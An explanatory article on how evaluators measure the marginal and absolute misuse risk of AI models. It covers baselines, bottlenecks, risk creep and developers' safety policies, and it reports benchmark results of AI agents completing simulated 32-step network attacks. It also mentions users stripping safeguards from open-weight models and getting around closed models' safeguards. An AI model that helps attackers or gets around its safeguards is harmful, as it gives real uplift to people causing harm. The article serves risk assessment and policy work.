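# Marginal risk and absolute risk in evaluating dual-use AI capabilities

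## What marginal risk and absolute risk mean

Marginal risk and absolute risk are two measures of the harm people might do with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Absolute risk is the total expected harm from a given kind of misuse, whatever its cause. Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between a world with a particular AI model and a world without it. AI companies and governments use these measures to decide how to release a model and what protections it needs.

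Suppose someone asks a chatbot how nerve agents stop a person from breathing, and it gives an accurate, well-organised explanation. A toxicologist would give the answer full marks. But the same explanation appears in toxicology textbooks and on public web pages that a search engine finds in seconds, so a person who meant to do harm would have gained little beyond saving a few minutes of reading. An evaluator needs to find out how much the model added, which tests of its knowledge alone cannot measure.

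### Capability and risk

Capability is what a model can do in a test, such as answering toxicology questions or finding a flaw in a program. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the size of that harm. A test score does not measure how likely or how large a harm would be.

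A capability is dual-use if it serves both useful and harmful ends. Skill at finding software flaws, for example, helps a company repair its products and helps a criminal break into them. In draft guidance from 2024, NIST explained that people apply the term to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and useful for many tasks, because these models could do both good and harm. NIST's own definition is narrower. It covers models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of its examples is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added protections against misuse, so the label describes what a model could do and not how much harm its release would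 cause.

To judge the risk a capability poses, an evaluator has to specify a threat actor, the person or group who would do the harm. NIST separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from non-state actors. For chemical and biological misuse, it describes three profiles of non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. The same answer from a model can carry different risks depending on who reads it. A trained chemist would learn nothing new from the chatbot's account of nerve agents, but it might help a beginner slightly.

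The evaluator also has to state a baseline, which is the set of tools, people and models they assume the threat actor already has. In the nerve-agent case, the baseline was a textbook and a search engine. A different baseline, such as a competitor's model, can change the conclusion. Uplift is the gain in a person's success, speed or reach at a task when they add the model to their other tools.

Safeguards are measures a developer takes to limit misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, running classifiers that detect and block dangerous exchanges, monitoring users, and restricting who has access. They matter to the definition of marginal risk because the comparison is about the model as people will be able to use it. A highly capable model may give a malicious user very little help if its safeguards hold, but if users can remove them, the evaluator has to assess the model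 without them.

### The difference and the ratio

Write R for the expected harm from one kind of misuse over a stated period, such as a year. In a simple case,

R = N × p × H

where N is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the average harm from a success. This is the absolute risk. Two comparisons follow from it:

Marginal risk = R(with model) − R(baseline)

Relative uplift = R(with model) ÷ R(baseline)

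*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Data61, part of the Australian research agency CSIRO, applies the same subtraction to an organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system, for example by substituting a language model for one of two human reviewers of applications. Its R covers reliability, fairness, privacy and cost, among other things. The result is positive if the new system has added risk and negative if it has reduced risk. Negative values are possible for misuse as well, because a model that helped defenders more than attackers would lower the expected harm.

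In a hypothetical example, a type of fraud is attempted 1,000 times a year, and 2% of attempts succeed, at a loss of $50,000 each. The absolute risk is $1 million a year. A new model raises the success rate to 3%, and because the fraud is now easier, the number of attempts rises to 1,200. Expected losses are now $1.8 million a year, so the marginal risk is $800,000 a year and the relative uplift is 1.8. A study that measured only the success rate would have found a 50% increase and missed the effect of the extra attempts.

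The difference and the ratio can each mislead when reported alone. If the yearly probability of a rare attack rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, it has increased tenfold, but the increase is only 0.009 percentage points, or about one additional attack every 11,000 years. A common attack whose yearly probability rises from 20% to 25% has become only a quarter more likely, but the increase of five percentage points means one additional attack every 20 years. If the two attacks do equal damage, the increase for the common one adds more than 500 times as much expected harm.

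The two attacks may not do equal damage, however, so comparing the changes in risk requires multiplying each change in probability by the harm the attack would do. Suppose the rare attack would kill a million people and the common one a hundred. The tenfold rise in the rare attack's probability then adds 90 expected deaths a year, while the common attack's rise from 20% to 25% adds five.

The ratio is also useful because a tenfold rise may mean that some barrier has begun to weaken, and two more tenfold rises would take the chance of the rare attack from 0.01% to 1%. But the ratio is undefined if the harm was impossible before the model existed, since the baseline is then zero. To avoid these problems, an evaluator should report the baseline level, the level with the model, and the severity of the harm, so that readers can calculate the other measures themselves.

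### Where the idea came from

Several fields have long compared new dangers with existing ones. The closest parallel is probably threat modelling in computer security, in which analysts describe an attacker, the attacker's goal and the available routes before judging how serious a weakness is. A weakness matters less if an easier way in already exists. NIST's guidance for AI similarly asks developers to draw up "threat profiles", each of which names an actor, a malicious task, how the model would help with it, and how harm would result.

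European transport regulation has a more formal version of this reasoning. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The brief also mentions the nuclear industry and occasional use of the reasoning in biosecurity research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a novel pathogen would introduce a new risk. The brief notes that such research takes place under strict regulatory oversight, which frontier AI does not have.

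GAMAB differs from the use of marginal risk in AI because it usually applies to replacements. A new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, and if it is no more dangerous, the total risk stays level or falls, so the comparison limits absolute risk. The same is true when a human reviewer is replaced, as in Chen and colleagues' work. A newly released AI model mostly adds to the tools that malicious people already have instead of replacing them. A rule that permits each new model to add a little risk is therefore weaker than GAMAB, which permits no added risk.

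The term "marginal risk" became prominent in AI policy during the debate over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once a developer has published the parameters, it cannot recall the copies or, by default, see what people do with them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Critics of open release argued that it would help people produce disinformation, scams and biological weapons. Defenders pointed to benefits for competition, research and transparency. By then, a US executive order had instructed the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and the European Union had partly exempted them from its AI Act.

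Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that much of this dispute lacked a comparison. They defined the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which those models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their main finding, from a survey of seven kinds of misuse, was that past studies had mostly failed to assess marginal risk clearly, and they proposed a six-step framework for doing so. They did judge the marginal risk low in some cases, including automated detection of software flaws, where they could draw on experience with earlier tools. But they were writing about the generation of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and expected the risk to change as models and defences developed.

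### Why evaluators compare, and what a comparison omits

One practical reason to use marginal risk is that absolute risk is hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophic outcomes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence from which to calculate their probability. There is no long record of AI-assisted biological attacks, for example. Chen and colleagues describe related obstacles in ordinary AI evaluation, where the true outcome may be unknowable, take years to appear, cost too much to establish, or go unrecorded because an organisation prefers not to investigate. They conclude that evaluators should estimate the difference between two systems without first measuring the absolute risk of either.

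Comparing risk with and without a model helps because some unknown quantities appear on both sides. Suppose a trial finds a success rate of 20% among people without the model and 25% among people with it. The ratio of expected successes is 1.25 whether the world contains ten such attackers or ten thousand, because the number of attackers cancels. An evaluator can therefore estimate the model's relative effect without knowing how many attackers there are, provided that the model does not create more of them.

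Marginal risk still depends on the number of attackers, even after the subtraction. If each attacker makes one attempt, the model adds an average of half a success with ten attackers and five hundred successes with ten thousand. Williams and colleagues write that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, and this seems right for the direction and proportional size of a change. But measuring marginal risk in lives or money still requires estimating the number of attackers and the harm each could do, which is a good part of what makes absolute risk hard to measure.

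Marginal risk is also the relevant quantity for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the developer controls only what the model adds. For example, withholding an explanation of nerve agents would not remove it from textbooks, and it would deprive students and doctors of a convenient source.

Marginal risk measures only the change from a baseline, so it is not sufficient for decisions that depend on whether the total risk is tolerable. If the yearly probability of a serious attack is already 20%, a model that raises it to 20.1% has added little, but a government might reasonably consider 20% unacceptable and look for ways to reduce it. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that people tend to accept an existing system because it has not yet failed badly or because they have nothing better, and that they rarely measure its risk.

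Small additions can also accumulate. If fifty models each added a tenth of a percentage point, the probability would rise from 20% to 25%, the same increase that counted as large in the earlier example, even though no single release would have looked large. Williams and colleagues warn of this build-up, usually called risk creep.

NIST explicitly adopted the marginal view in its draft guidance, AI 800-1, which applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". Developers who follow the guidance, which is voluntary, estimate the likelihood and impact of harm for each threat profile and compare the model with the tools that threat actors already have, including existing AI models. The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, issued the first version in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after NIST had received comments from more than 70 experts. No final version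 appears to have followed, since NIST (2026) still listed the second version as a current draft on 2 March 2026. The institute has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In the draft, NIST addresses what is tolerable by asking developers to document why they judged the risks of a deployment to be within their organisation's "risk tolerances", which may reflect legal obligations. But the developer sets the tolerance, and because the guidance covers marginal risk, the developer has to find tolerable only the risk that its own model adds.

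## Why a highly capable model can add little risk

A model adds risk only if its abilities change something that determines how much harm people do. The formula R = N × p × H treats all attempts as a single number, so it cannot distinguish between more people attacking and the same people attacking more often. Splitting N into two factors gives

R = A × F × p × H

where A is the number of threat actors, F the number of attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the average damage from a success. In the fraud example above, the original 1,000 attempts a year might come from 100 fraudsters who each try ten times, which leaves the expected harm unchanged.

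*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these four factors to nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and espionage. The team estimated each factor for attackers who made little or no use of AI, then estimated how it would change if attackers had models of a given ability. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one case, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the full set, the team used language models prompted to act as experts, and it advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

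No single factor was the main source of added risk across the nine cases. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts reasoned that more frequent attacks would increase the risk of police detection and require infrastructure that attackers lacked. A model that sped up attacks would therefore not necessarily lead to many more of them.

### Three ways to raise the factors

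In its draft guidance, NIST describes three ways a model could increase the scale or effectiveness of cyberattacks, each corresponding to one of the factors. Accessibility raises the number of actors, for example if a model can reliably coach a beginner through every phase of an attack. Automation raises the number of attempts per actor by taking over slow work, such as gathering public information about a target. Attainment raises the chance of success by letting attackers use better techniques. None of the three corresponds directly to damage per success, but a model can also raise that by letting attackers pursue larger and more valuable victims.

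NIST gives the example of a model that automates a task currently taking 20% of an attacker's time. An attack that took ten hours now takes eight, so in a 40-hour week the attacker can carry out five attacks instead of four, or 1.25 times as many (1 ÷ 0.8). If everything else stays the same, expected harm is 1.25 times the baseline and the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

This calculation already assumes that the model does the task perfectly and instantly, so a more capable model would save the attacker more time only if it could also take over other parts of the attack. In general, automating a share s of the attacker's time multiplies the number of attacks by 1 ÷ (1 − s), which doubles it at 50% and increases it tenfold at 90%. A model can be far better than any human at one task and still have a small effect if that task took up little of the attacker's time.

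NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. The effect could be smaller than the formula gives, because the additional targets may be harder to compromise than the original ones were on average. If the extra attacks in the example succeeded half as often as the original ones, harm would rise by 12.5% instead of 25%. The effect could also be larger, because cheaper attacks may appeal to more people. With 20% more attackers, harm would rise by 50% (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5). NIST suggests that organisations identify whether such effects raise or lower harm and correct for them, or use a model of risk that includes them.

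### Why the factors may barely change

One reason for a low result is that attackers already have substitutes. NIST points out that existing tools may serve them better than a foundation model would. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a proposal for common safety thresholds across AI companies, give a formula that helps to show the effect. An intruder can enter a computer network either by phishing an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If the two routes succeed independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that at least one works is

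1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose phishing already works 80% of the time and a new model offers a second, independent route that works 50% of the time. The attacker's chance of getting in rises from 80% to 90%. If phishing worked only 10% of the time, the same model would raise the chance from 10% to 55%. The model is equally capable in both cases, but it adds less risk in the first because the attacker already had a method that usually worked.

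A model may also add little risk because it helps with one step while the attacker remains stuck at another. NIST notes that serious harms often require a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compares an actor's resources to a ladder and the point at which an attack becomes feasible to a gate. A model can add rungs, but the actor cannot reach the gate while others are missing. For example, a model might explain how to enrich uranium to someone who has no centrifuges, or write propaganda for someone who has no audience that would trust it.

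Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. They expect language models to help mostly with planning and with the parts of later stages that depend on written information. The main barriers to obtaining, formulating and delivering an agent are physical or consist of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Most existing tests measure the informational stages, and there are no agreed tests of what AI adds to formulation and delivery. A model can therefore score very well on the available tests without helping with the steps that stop most attackers.

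Existing defences can also prevent a more capable model from adding much risk. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email and operating system filters, which detect phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. If a filter works by checking the sender's address, better prose will not get more messages past it. But a filter that stops 99% of messages still lets through ten times as many when attackers send ten times as many. The protection therefore depends on whether the model improves the quality of attacks or increases their number. Defences that rely on human labour are especially vulnerable to volume, and Kapoor and colleagues mention the danger that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse will overwhelm police resources.

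Finally, the people who gain an ability from a model may not want to use it for harm, and the people who want to cause harm may already have it. NIST asks developers to consider the number of malicious actors and their motivations, willingness and capacity. Suppose 50 people are able and willing to carry out a certain attack, and a model gives the ability to a million more. If one in ten million of them would attack, the model adds an expected 0.1 attackers. If one in ten thousand would, it adds 100 and triples the total. Evaluators can test what people are able to do with a model, but they usually have to guess how many would do it, and in this example the estimate of added risk depends on that guess.

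Highly skilled attackers may need little help. Murray and colleagues estimated that expected harm from the most sophisticated espionage was lower with the AI models available in late 2025 than without them. The simulated experts thought the tools would hinder such operators and sometimes mislead them. This is weak evidence, because Murray and colleagues attribute part of the decrease to the way the simulated experts expressed their uncertainty. Still, an elite team would plausibly gain less than a beginner from the same advice.

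### Two models of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step or resource that limits how much harm an actor can do. Two simple ways to represent a bottleneck mathematically give different results when an AI model improves some other step.

In a product model, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds. Both Murray and colleagues and Anterola and colleagues use this structure. The chance of success is the product of the chances of the separate steps, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have already worked. Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of finding a correct procedure and then a 0.04 chance of carrying it out:

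0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036

A model that always supplied the correct procedure would raise the first number to 1 and the chance of success from 0.036 to 0.04, an increase of about 11%. A model that raised the second number to 0.4 would raise the chance of success to 0.36, ten times the original. The first model would add much less risk than the second, even though it would score 100% on a test of its step and an attacker using the second model would still fail at the other step more often than not.

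Improving a step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1 ÷ p, where p is the chance of success at that step before the improvement. Even a highly capable model therefore adds little at a step that already works 90% of the time, because it can multiply the overall chance by at most 1.11. The limit is 25 for a step that works 4% of the time.

In the product model, improving an easier step can also matter. If the first step had a 0.3 chance of success instead of 0.9, doubling it to 0.6 would double the overall chance. The absolute increase would be small, from 0.012 to 0.024, but an evaluator would be wrong to dismiss it just because the hardest step had not changed.

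A minimum model is more suitable for a continuing operation in which each stage can handle only so much. Output then equals the capacity of the most limited stage. Consider a propaganda operation that can write 500 posts a day but has only enough working social media accounts to publish 40:

min(500, 40) = 40

Suppose a disinformation operation can publish only 40 posts a day. If a model lets it write 50,000 a day, it still publishes 40. Increasing one capacity doesn't increase output if another is the limit. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about real disinformation. They think maintaining accounts and avoiding moderation probably costs more than writing. Financial crime can be limited in the same way if thieves steal more access than they can turn into money.

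Most real operations have features of both models. In a phishing campaign, for instance, each attempt has some chance of success, but the gang may have only a few people to deal with the victims who respond. An evaluator who used only the product model would predict that better messages lead to proportionally more losses, and would miss the limit on staff.

### When a later model removes the bottleneck

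A finding that a model adds little risk can abruptly stop being true, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a second model lets the propaganda operation run enough accounts to publish 5,000 posts a day. Output rises from 40 posts a day to 5,000, because the operation already had far more posts than it could publish. Without the writing model, output would have risen only to 500. An evaluator who tested the writing model on release would have been right to report no added risk, but the model now accounts for much of the increase.

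The same happens when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. In the earlier example, raising the second step's probability from 0.04 to 0.4 increases how much perfecting the first step adds to the chance of success, from 0.004 to 0.04.

An attack with many steps can become much more likely to succeed even if no single step improves very much. If an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, that rises to about 52%. A test of any one step would show an improvement of only eight percentage points.

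Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated corporate network in which an AI agent must complete 32 steps to finish an attack. The table shows four of the models, each of which could use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
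| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the average number of steps rose by six, while full attacks went from none to six in ten. The average is a poor guide to how many attacks a model finishes, since GPT-5.5 had the same average as Mythos Preview but finished fewer. With only 10 or 15 runs per model, the rates are very uncertain. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview found three completions instead of six, and Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. They also caution that success on the simulated network does not directly estimate success in real cybercrime. The results are evidence of a jump in capability, but how much risk it added depends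 on the other factors.

Such a jump is hard to predict from estimates of the separate steps. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated probabilities for a similar class of attacker and got a success rate of 0.084, compared with Mythos Preview's measured rate of 0.60. The two figures describe different attacks. The estimates came from a model of ransomware, in which AI helped most with gaining entry and running malicious code, whereas the hard parts on the simulated network were moving between machines and extracting data. When the estimates for those two parts were varied, the product stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, and Anterola and colleagues treat the product as a placeholder.

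Murray and colleagues also found signs of bottlenecks in their simulated experts' reasoning. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts consistently wrote that the AI of late 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, which are techniques that take advantage of software flaws. They expected that a model able to solve every task in the study's two benchmarks probably could help, and this raised the estimated chance of a successful attack.

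A finding of low marginal risk should therefore name the bottleneck it depends on. If an evaluator reports only that a model added little risk, readers cannot tell when to repeat the assessment. If the evaluator also reports that attackers still could not move between machines, for example, a later model's success at that task is a clear reason to repeat it. Musheno similarly recommends that evaluators report which bottleneck a model weakens and which human interventions and physical constraints remain.

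### A framework for assessing marginal risk

The framework that Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 is a way to check whether an argument about marginal risk has covered the necessary ground. They designed it for open-weight models, but most of it applies to any model. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including how people would carry out the misuse, who they are and what resources they have.
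2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Provide evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the new risk, including with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

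The first step covers the actors and their resources, and the second and third cover substitutes and defences. Bottlenecks have no step of their own, so an evaluator has to look for them when describing how the misuse would work and what the model adds. The fourth step can also include a comparison with a closed model, which people can use only through its developer. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming a closed release is safe, because users can sometimes get around its safeguards.

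The fifth step makes the assessment partly a forecast of how well defenders will adapt. A new form of fraud might cause heavy losses for a few months and then decline as banks adjust, or defenders might find no practical response. Two models that add the same risk on the day of release could therefore add very different amounts over several years.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse they surveyed. Only one, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) on child sexual abuse material, addressed all six steps. It established that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined, described the existing legal and technical defences, and explained what open-weight models added, including a greater burden on the moderators and police who have to identify real victims. The other six were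 incomplete:

| Misuse | Main gaps that Kapoor and colleagues identified |
|---|---|
| Personalised phishing | How well email services and operating systems already stop such messages |
| Malware | How common such attacks already are, and what open-weight models add to the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | Whether the content influences people, and what it costs to distribute |
| Biological weapons | What an attacker could do without a model, using information on the internet |
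| Voice-cloning scams | How well existing defences work, with little comparison to closed models or other technology |
| Altered intimate images | What defences already exist, and how open-weight models compare with closed models or Photoshop |

Several of these gaps involve factors that can keep marginal risk low. The biological study did not cover substitutes, the phishing study said little about defences, and the disinformation study did not cover the later steps that might limit an operation. Any of these omissions could make a model look more dangerous than it was.

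But the review does not show that the marginal risk was low in the six cases. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily flawed, and that a study did not have to compare open-weight models with anything to be included. They conclude that the six studies alone were insufficient to demonstrate an increase in risk, but the studies are equally insufficient to rule one out. The review also covers only one study for each kind of misuse, all from 2023 or earlier, so it is better evidence of how people were arguing then than of the risk of current models.

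Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not provide a way to weigh added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### A modest capability with a large marginal risk

A model can also add considerable risk with a capability that is not very impressive. Kapoor and colleagues' main example is altering images to show real people in sexually explicit ways without their consent. This risk was already substantial before open-weight image models became widely available. People had long used Photoshop for this, and simpler face-swapping tools had become popular in the previous decade. One Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

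Those models made the misuse much easier. A user could retrain an open-weight model to produce images of a particular person, then share the retrained model so that people with no technical skill could make more. Users could easily get around the developers' safeguards. Many of the models could run on a phone or laptop, so users did not need an online service that might have refused them.

Of the four factors, the number of people able to make such images probably changed the most, and each of them could also make more. A skilled Photoshop user could already produce a convincing picture, so a test that compared the model with an expert might have found little improvement. But Photoshop was a substitute only for people who knew how to use it. Many of the people who gained the ability also had a motive, since perpetrators often make images of people they know.

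No difficult later step limited the harm either. An altered image can hurt its victim as soon as someone shares it or uses it for blackmail, whereas a person with instructions for making a nerve agent still has to obtain the ingredients and do the chemistry.

Existing defences were not enough to offset the change. Large platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit organisation coordinates removals across several of them, but people can move to smaller or encrypted services. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was feasible to act against distribution of the images and against models specially adapted to produce them, but generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying models.

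Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open-weight image models considerable, but judged it low at the time for automated detection of software flaws. For images, they relied on documented incidents and a comparison of how easy the tools were to use. They did not estimate how many images people would have made without open-weight models, so the evidence that misuse increased is stronger than the evidence of how much. The evidence also dates from early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing the models already in circulation even if future ones had robust safeguards. A later image model of similar ability might therefore add little risk, while the absolute risk remained high.

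## How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

An evaluator who compared a new image model with Photoshop, instead of with the image models already in circulation, would find a lot of added risk. That comparison measures the combined effect of AI image models rather than that of the new release alone.

### The baselines in use

At least eight baselines are possible, and each suits a different question.

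| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| No tools | How much does the model help someone who would otherwise rely on memory and guesswork? |
| Web search | How much does it help someone who can already look things up? |
| Technology of a fixed year | How much has the risk changed since that year? |
| The developer's previous model | What did the developer's latest work add? |
| The best model on the market | Can people do anything with the model that they could not do with a competitor's? |
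| The best open-weight model | Can people do anything with it that they could not already do without a developer watching? |
| A human expert | Could the model stand in for a specialist? |
| A more restricted release of the same model | What does wider access add? |

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation as an example of comparing a model with its developer's previous one. In it, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

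Unlike the other baselines, comparison with a human expert measures a model's capability but usually not the harm it adds. A novice with a model may do much worse than an expert but still far better than the same novice without it. The expert belongs in the baseline only if the threat actor could have recruited one. A state with its own laboratories could, but a lone attacker probably could not.

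### One measurement, four results

Suppose evaluators give groups of novices different tools for completing a dangerous task and record how often each group succeeds. The figures are invented.

| Tools | Success rate | Points the new model adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 22 | 12 |
| Web search | 10% | 14 | 2.4 |
| Last year's models | 18% | 6 | 1.3 |
| Best open-weight model | 22% | 2 | 1.1 |
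| New model | 24% | | |

The new model's success rate is always 24%, but the added risk is 22, 14, 6 or 2 percentage points, depending on the baseline. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that added more than five points, the new model would need them under every baseline except the best open-weight model. If the limit were ten points, it would also not need them when compared with last year's models. A developer that chose its baseline after seeing the results could reach either verdict without changing its policy.

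The most lenient figure, two points, rests on the assumption that every novice would otherwise have used the best open-weight model. Williams and colleagues question such assumptions. Malicious users may not know which model would help them most, and they may find an open-weight model harder to set up than the service they already use. If half the novices would have stayed with last year's models, the average success rate without the new model would be 20%, and the new model would add four points instead of two. The baseline should be what threat actors would otherwise have used, which may be worse than the best option available.

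For the same reason, the most capable competitor may be the wrong comparison. A closed model might take novices to 30% if it answered freely, but have safeguards so effective that novices get no further with it than with a search engine. On capability alone, the new model looks six points less dangerous than this competitor. But novices cannot use the competitor for this task, so the new model still adds two points to what they can do with the open-weight one.

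The estimated risk of publishing a model's parameters, rather than offering it as a monitored service with effective safeguards, also depends on which other tools the baseline includes. Suppose a group would succeed 24% of the time with the published model and 10% of the time with only the monitored service and a search engine. Publishing would appear to add 14 percentage points. Outside the trial, however, the same people could also download an existing open-weight model and succeed 22% of the time, so publishing would add only two points.

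*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own existing systems or only those of its competitors. If one developer had made all of last year's models in the example, it would have raised the success rate from 10% to 18%. Including those models in the baseline would then treat that increase as background risk.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the same developer's previous open-weight release, and calls the practice a "slippery slope". The objection is stronger for open-weight models because their published parameters stay in the baseline permanently, whereas withdrawing a dangerous closed model lowers the baseline again.

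### Fixed and moving baselines

Most of these choices are between a fixed baseline and one that moves. Alaga and Chen (2025) call these pre-AI and post-AI baselines in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it moves whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. In the example, the pre-AI baseline of web search gives 14 points, while the post-AI baseline of the best open-weight model gives two.

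The label "pre-AI" is a little imprecise. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so two evaluators who both use "2023 technology" as their baseline could disagree about whether to include it. A list of permitted tools would define the baseline more clearly than a year does. "Last year's models" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a fixed list or one that the evaluator updates every year.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate risk in a world without language models. Analysts start from base rates (the frequencies of similar past events), add case studies and incident reports, and ask a specialist to review each scenario. This will probably become harder, because recent records of fraud and hacking increasingly include AI-assisted attacks. Some harms, such as people losing control of an AI system, cannot happen without AI, so their pre-AI baseline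 is zero and their marginal risk equals their absolute risk.

When Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies, they found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which type of baseline they used. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described its members' approaches in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in June 2025, and the differences were large:

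- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model, before considering safeguards.
- Microsoft compared a model with currently available tools and information, including open-weight models.
- Meta considered whether a model made possible "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that people could not achieve with existing resources, including other frontier models.
- Amazon compared a model with publicly available research and existing tools, which might or might not include other AI models.

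If search represents what was available in 2023, Anthropic would have recorded 14 points for the model in the example, and Microsoft would have recorded two. A reader who saw only those scores would conclude that Anthropic's model was much more dangerous, though the two could be identical. A separate provision, like OpenAI's, also let Anthropic relax safeguards after a competitor's release, so even one company's policy could contain both types of baseline.

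Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A developer can easily follow the advice on disclosure by itself. Reducing the aggregate risk is much harder because it depends on every developer's models and on defences that no developer controls. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open problem how to assess risk in a way that is comparable between developers and accounts for how risk accumulates across the industry.

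### Risk creep

The Frontier Model Forum says this accumulation, the risk creep mentioned earlier, can result from comparing each model with whatever is already available. (The Forum uses "marginal risk" only for this comparison with a moving baseline, a narrower sense than the one used here.) It adds that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone else by releasing a risky model.

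Suppose a developer may release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than 25%, and each new model raises it by 20%. After n releases, the total risk is 1.2ⁿ times the original:

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Total risk (original = 1) | Amount added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 20% | 6.2 | 1.0 |

If each release raises risk by 20% over the previous one, every release passes a 25% limit measured against its predecessor, but after ten releases the risk is 6.2 times what it was at the start. The tenth release alone adds slightly more risk than existed at the start. If the same limit were measured against a fixed baseline, the first release would pass at 20% and the second would fail at 44%.

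Stating the limit as a percentage causes part of the problem, because the permitted addition grows with the total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms. If each release could add no more than a fifth of the original risk, ten releases would at most triple it. The total would still rise, but linearly instead of exponentially.

A developer could also use a moving baseline to divide a large increase in risk into small ones. A model that was 44% riskier than anything available would fail the 25% test. But if the developer first released a version that was 20% riskier, the full model would be only 20% riskier than that version, and both would pass. Frequent releases have the same effect even if the developer doesn't intend to evade the rule.

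Industries with a longer safety record usually limit total risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Starting from one in a million, 26 annual increases of 20% would take a plant past the unacceptable level. An inspector who compared each year's risk only with the previous year's would see a 20% rise each time.

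The arithmetic shows what a rule would permit and is not evidence that AI risk has grown at this rate. It assumes that every release raises the risk and that defences stay the same. If each release raised the risk by 20% and defenders then cut it by a sixth, the risk would return to its earlier level each time (1.2 × 5/6 = 1). But a developer that looked only at its own 20% would not know whether defenders had made that cut.

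### The case for each type

The best reason to use a moving baseline is that it shows what withholding a particular model would achieve. In the example, withholding the model would lower novices' success rate from 24% to 22%. The 14-point increase measured against search would be a poor guide to this decision, because withholding the model would not bring the rate back to 10%.

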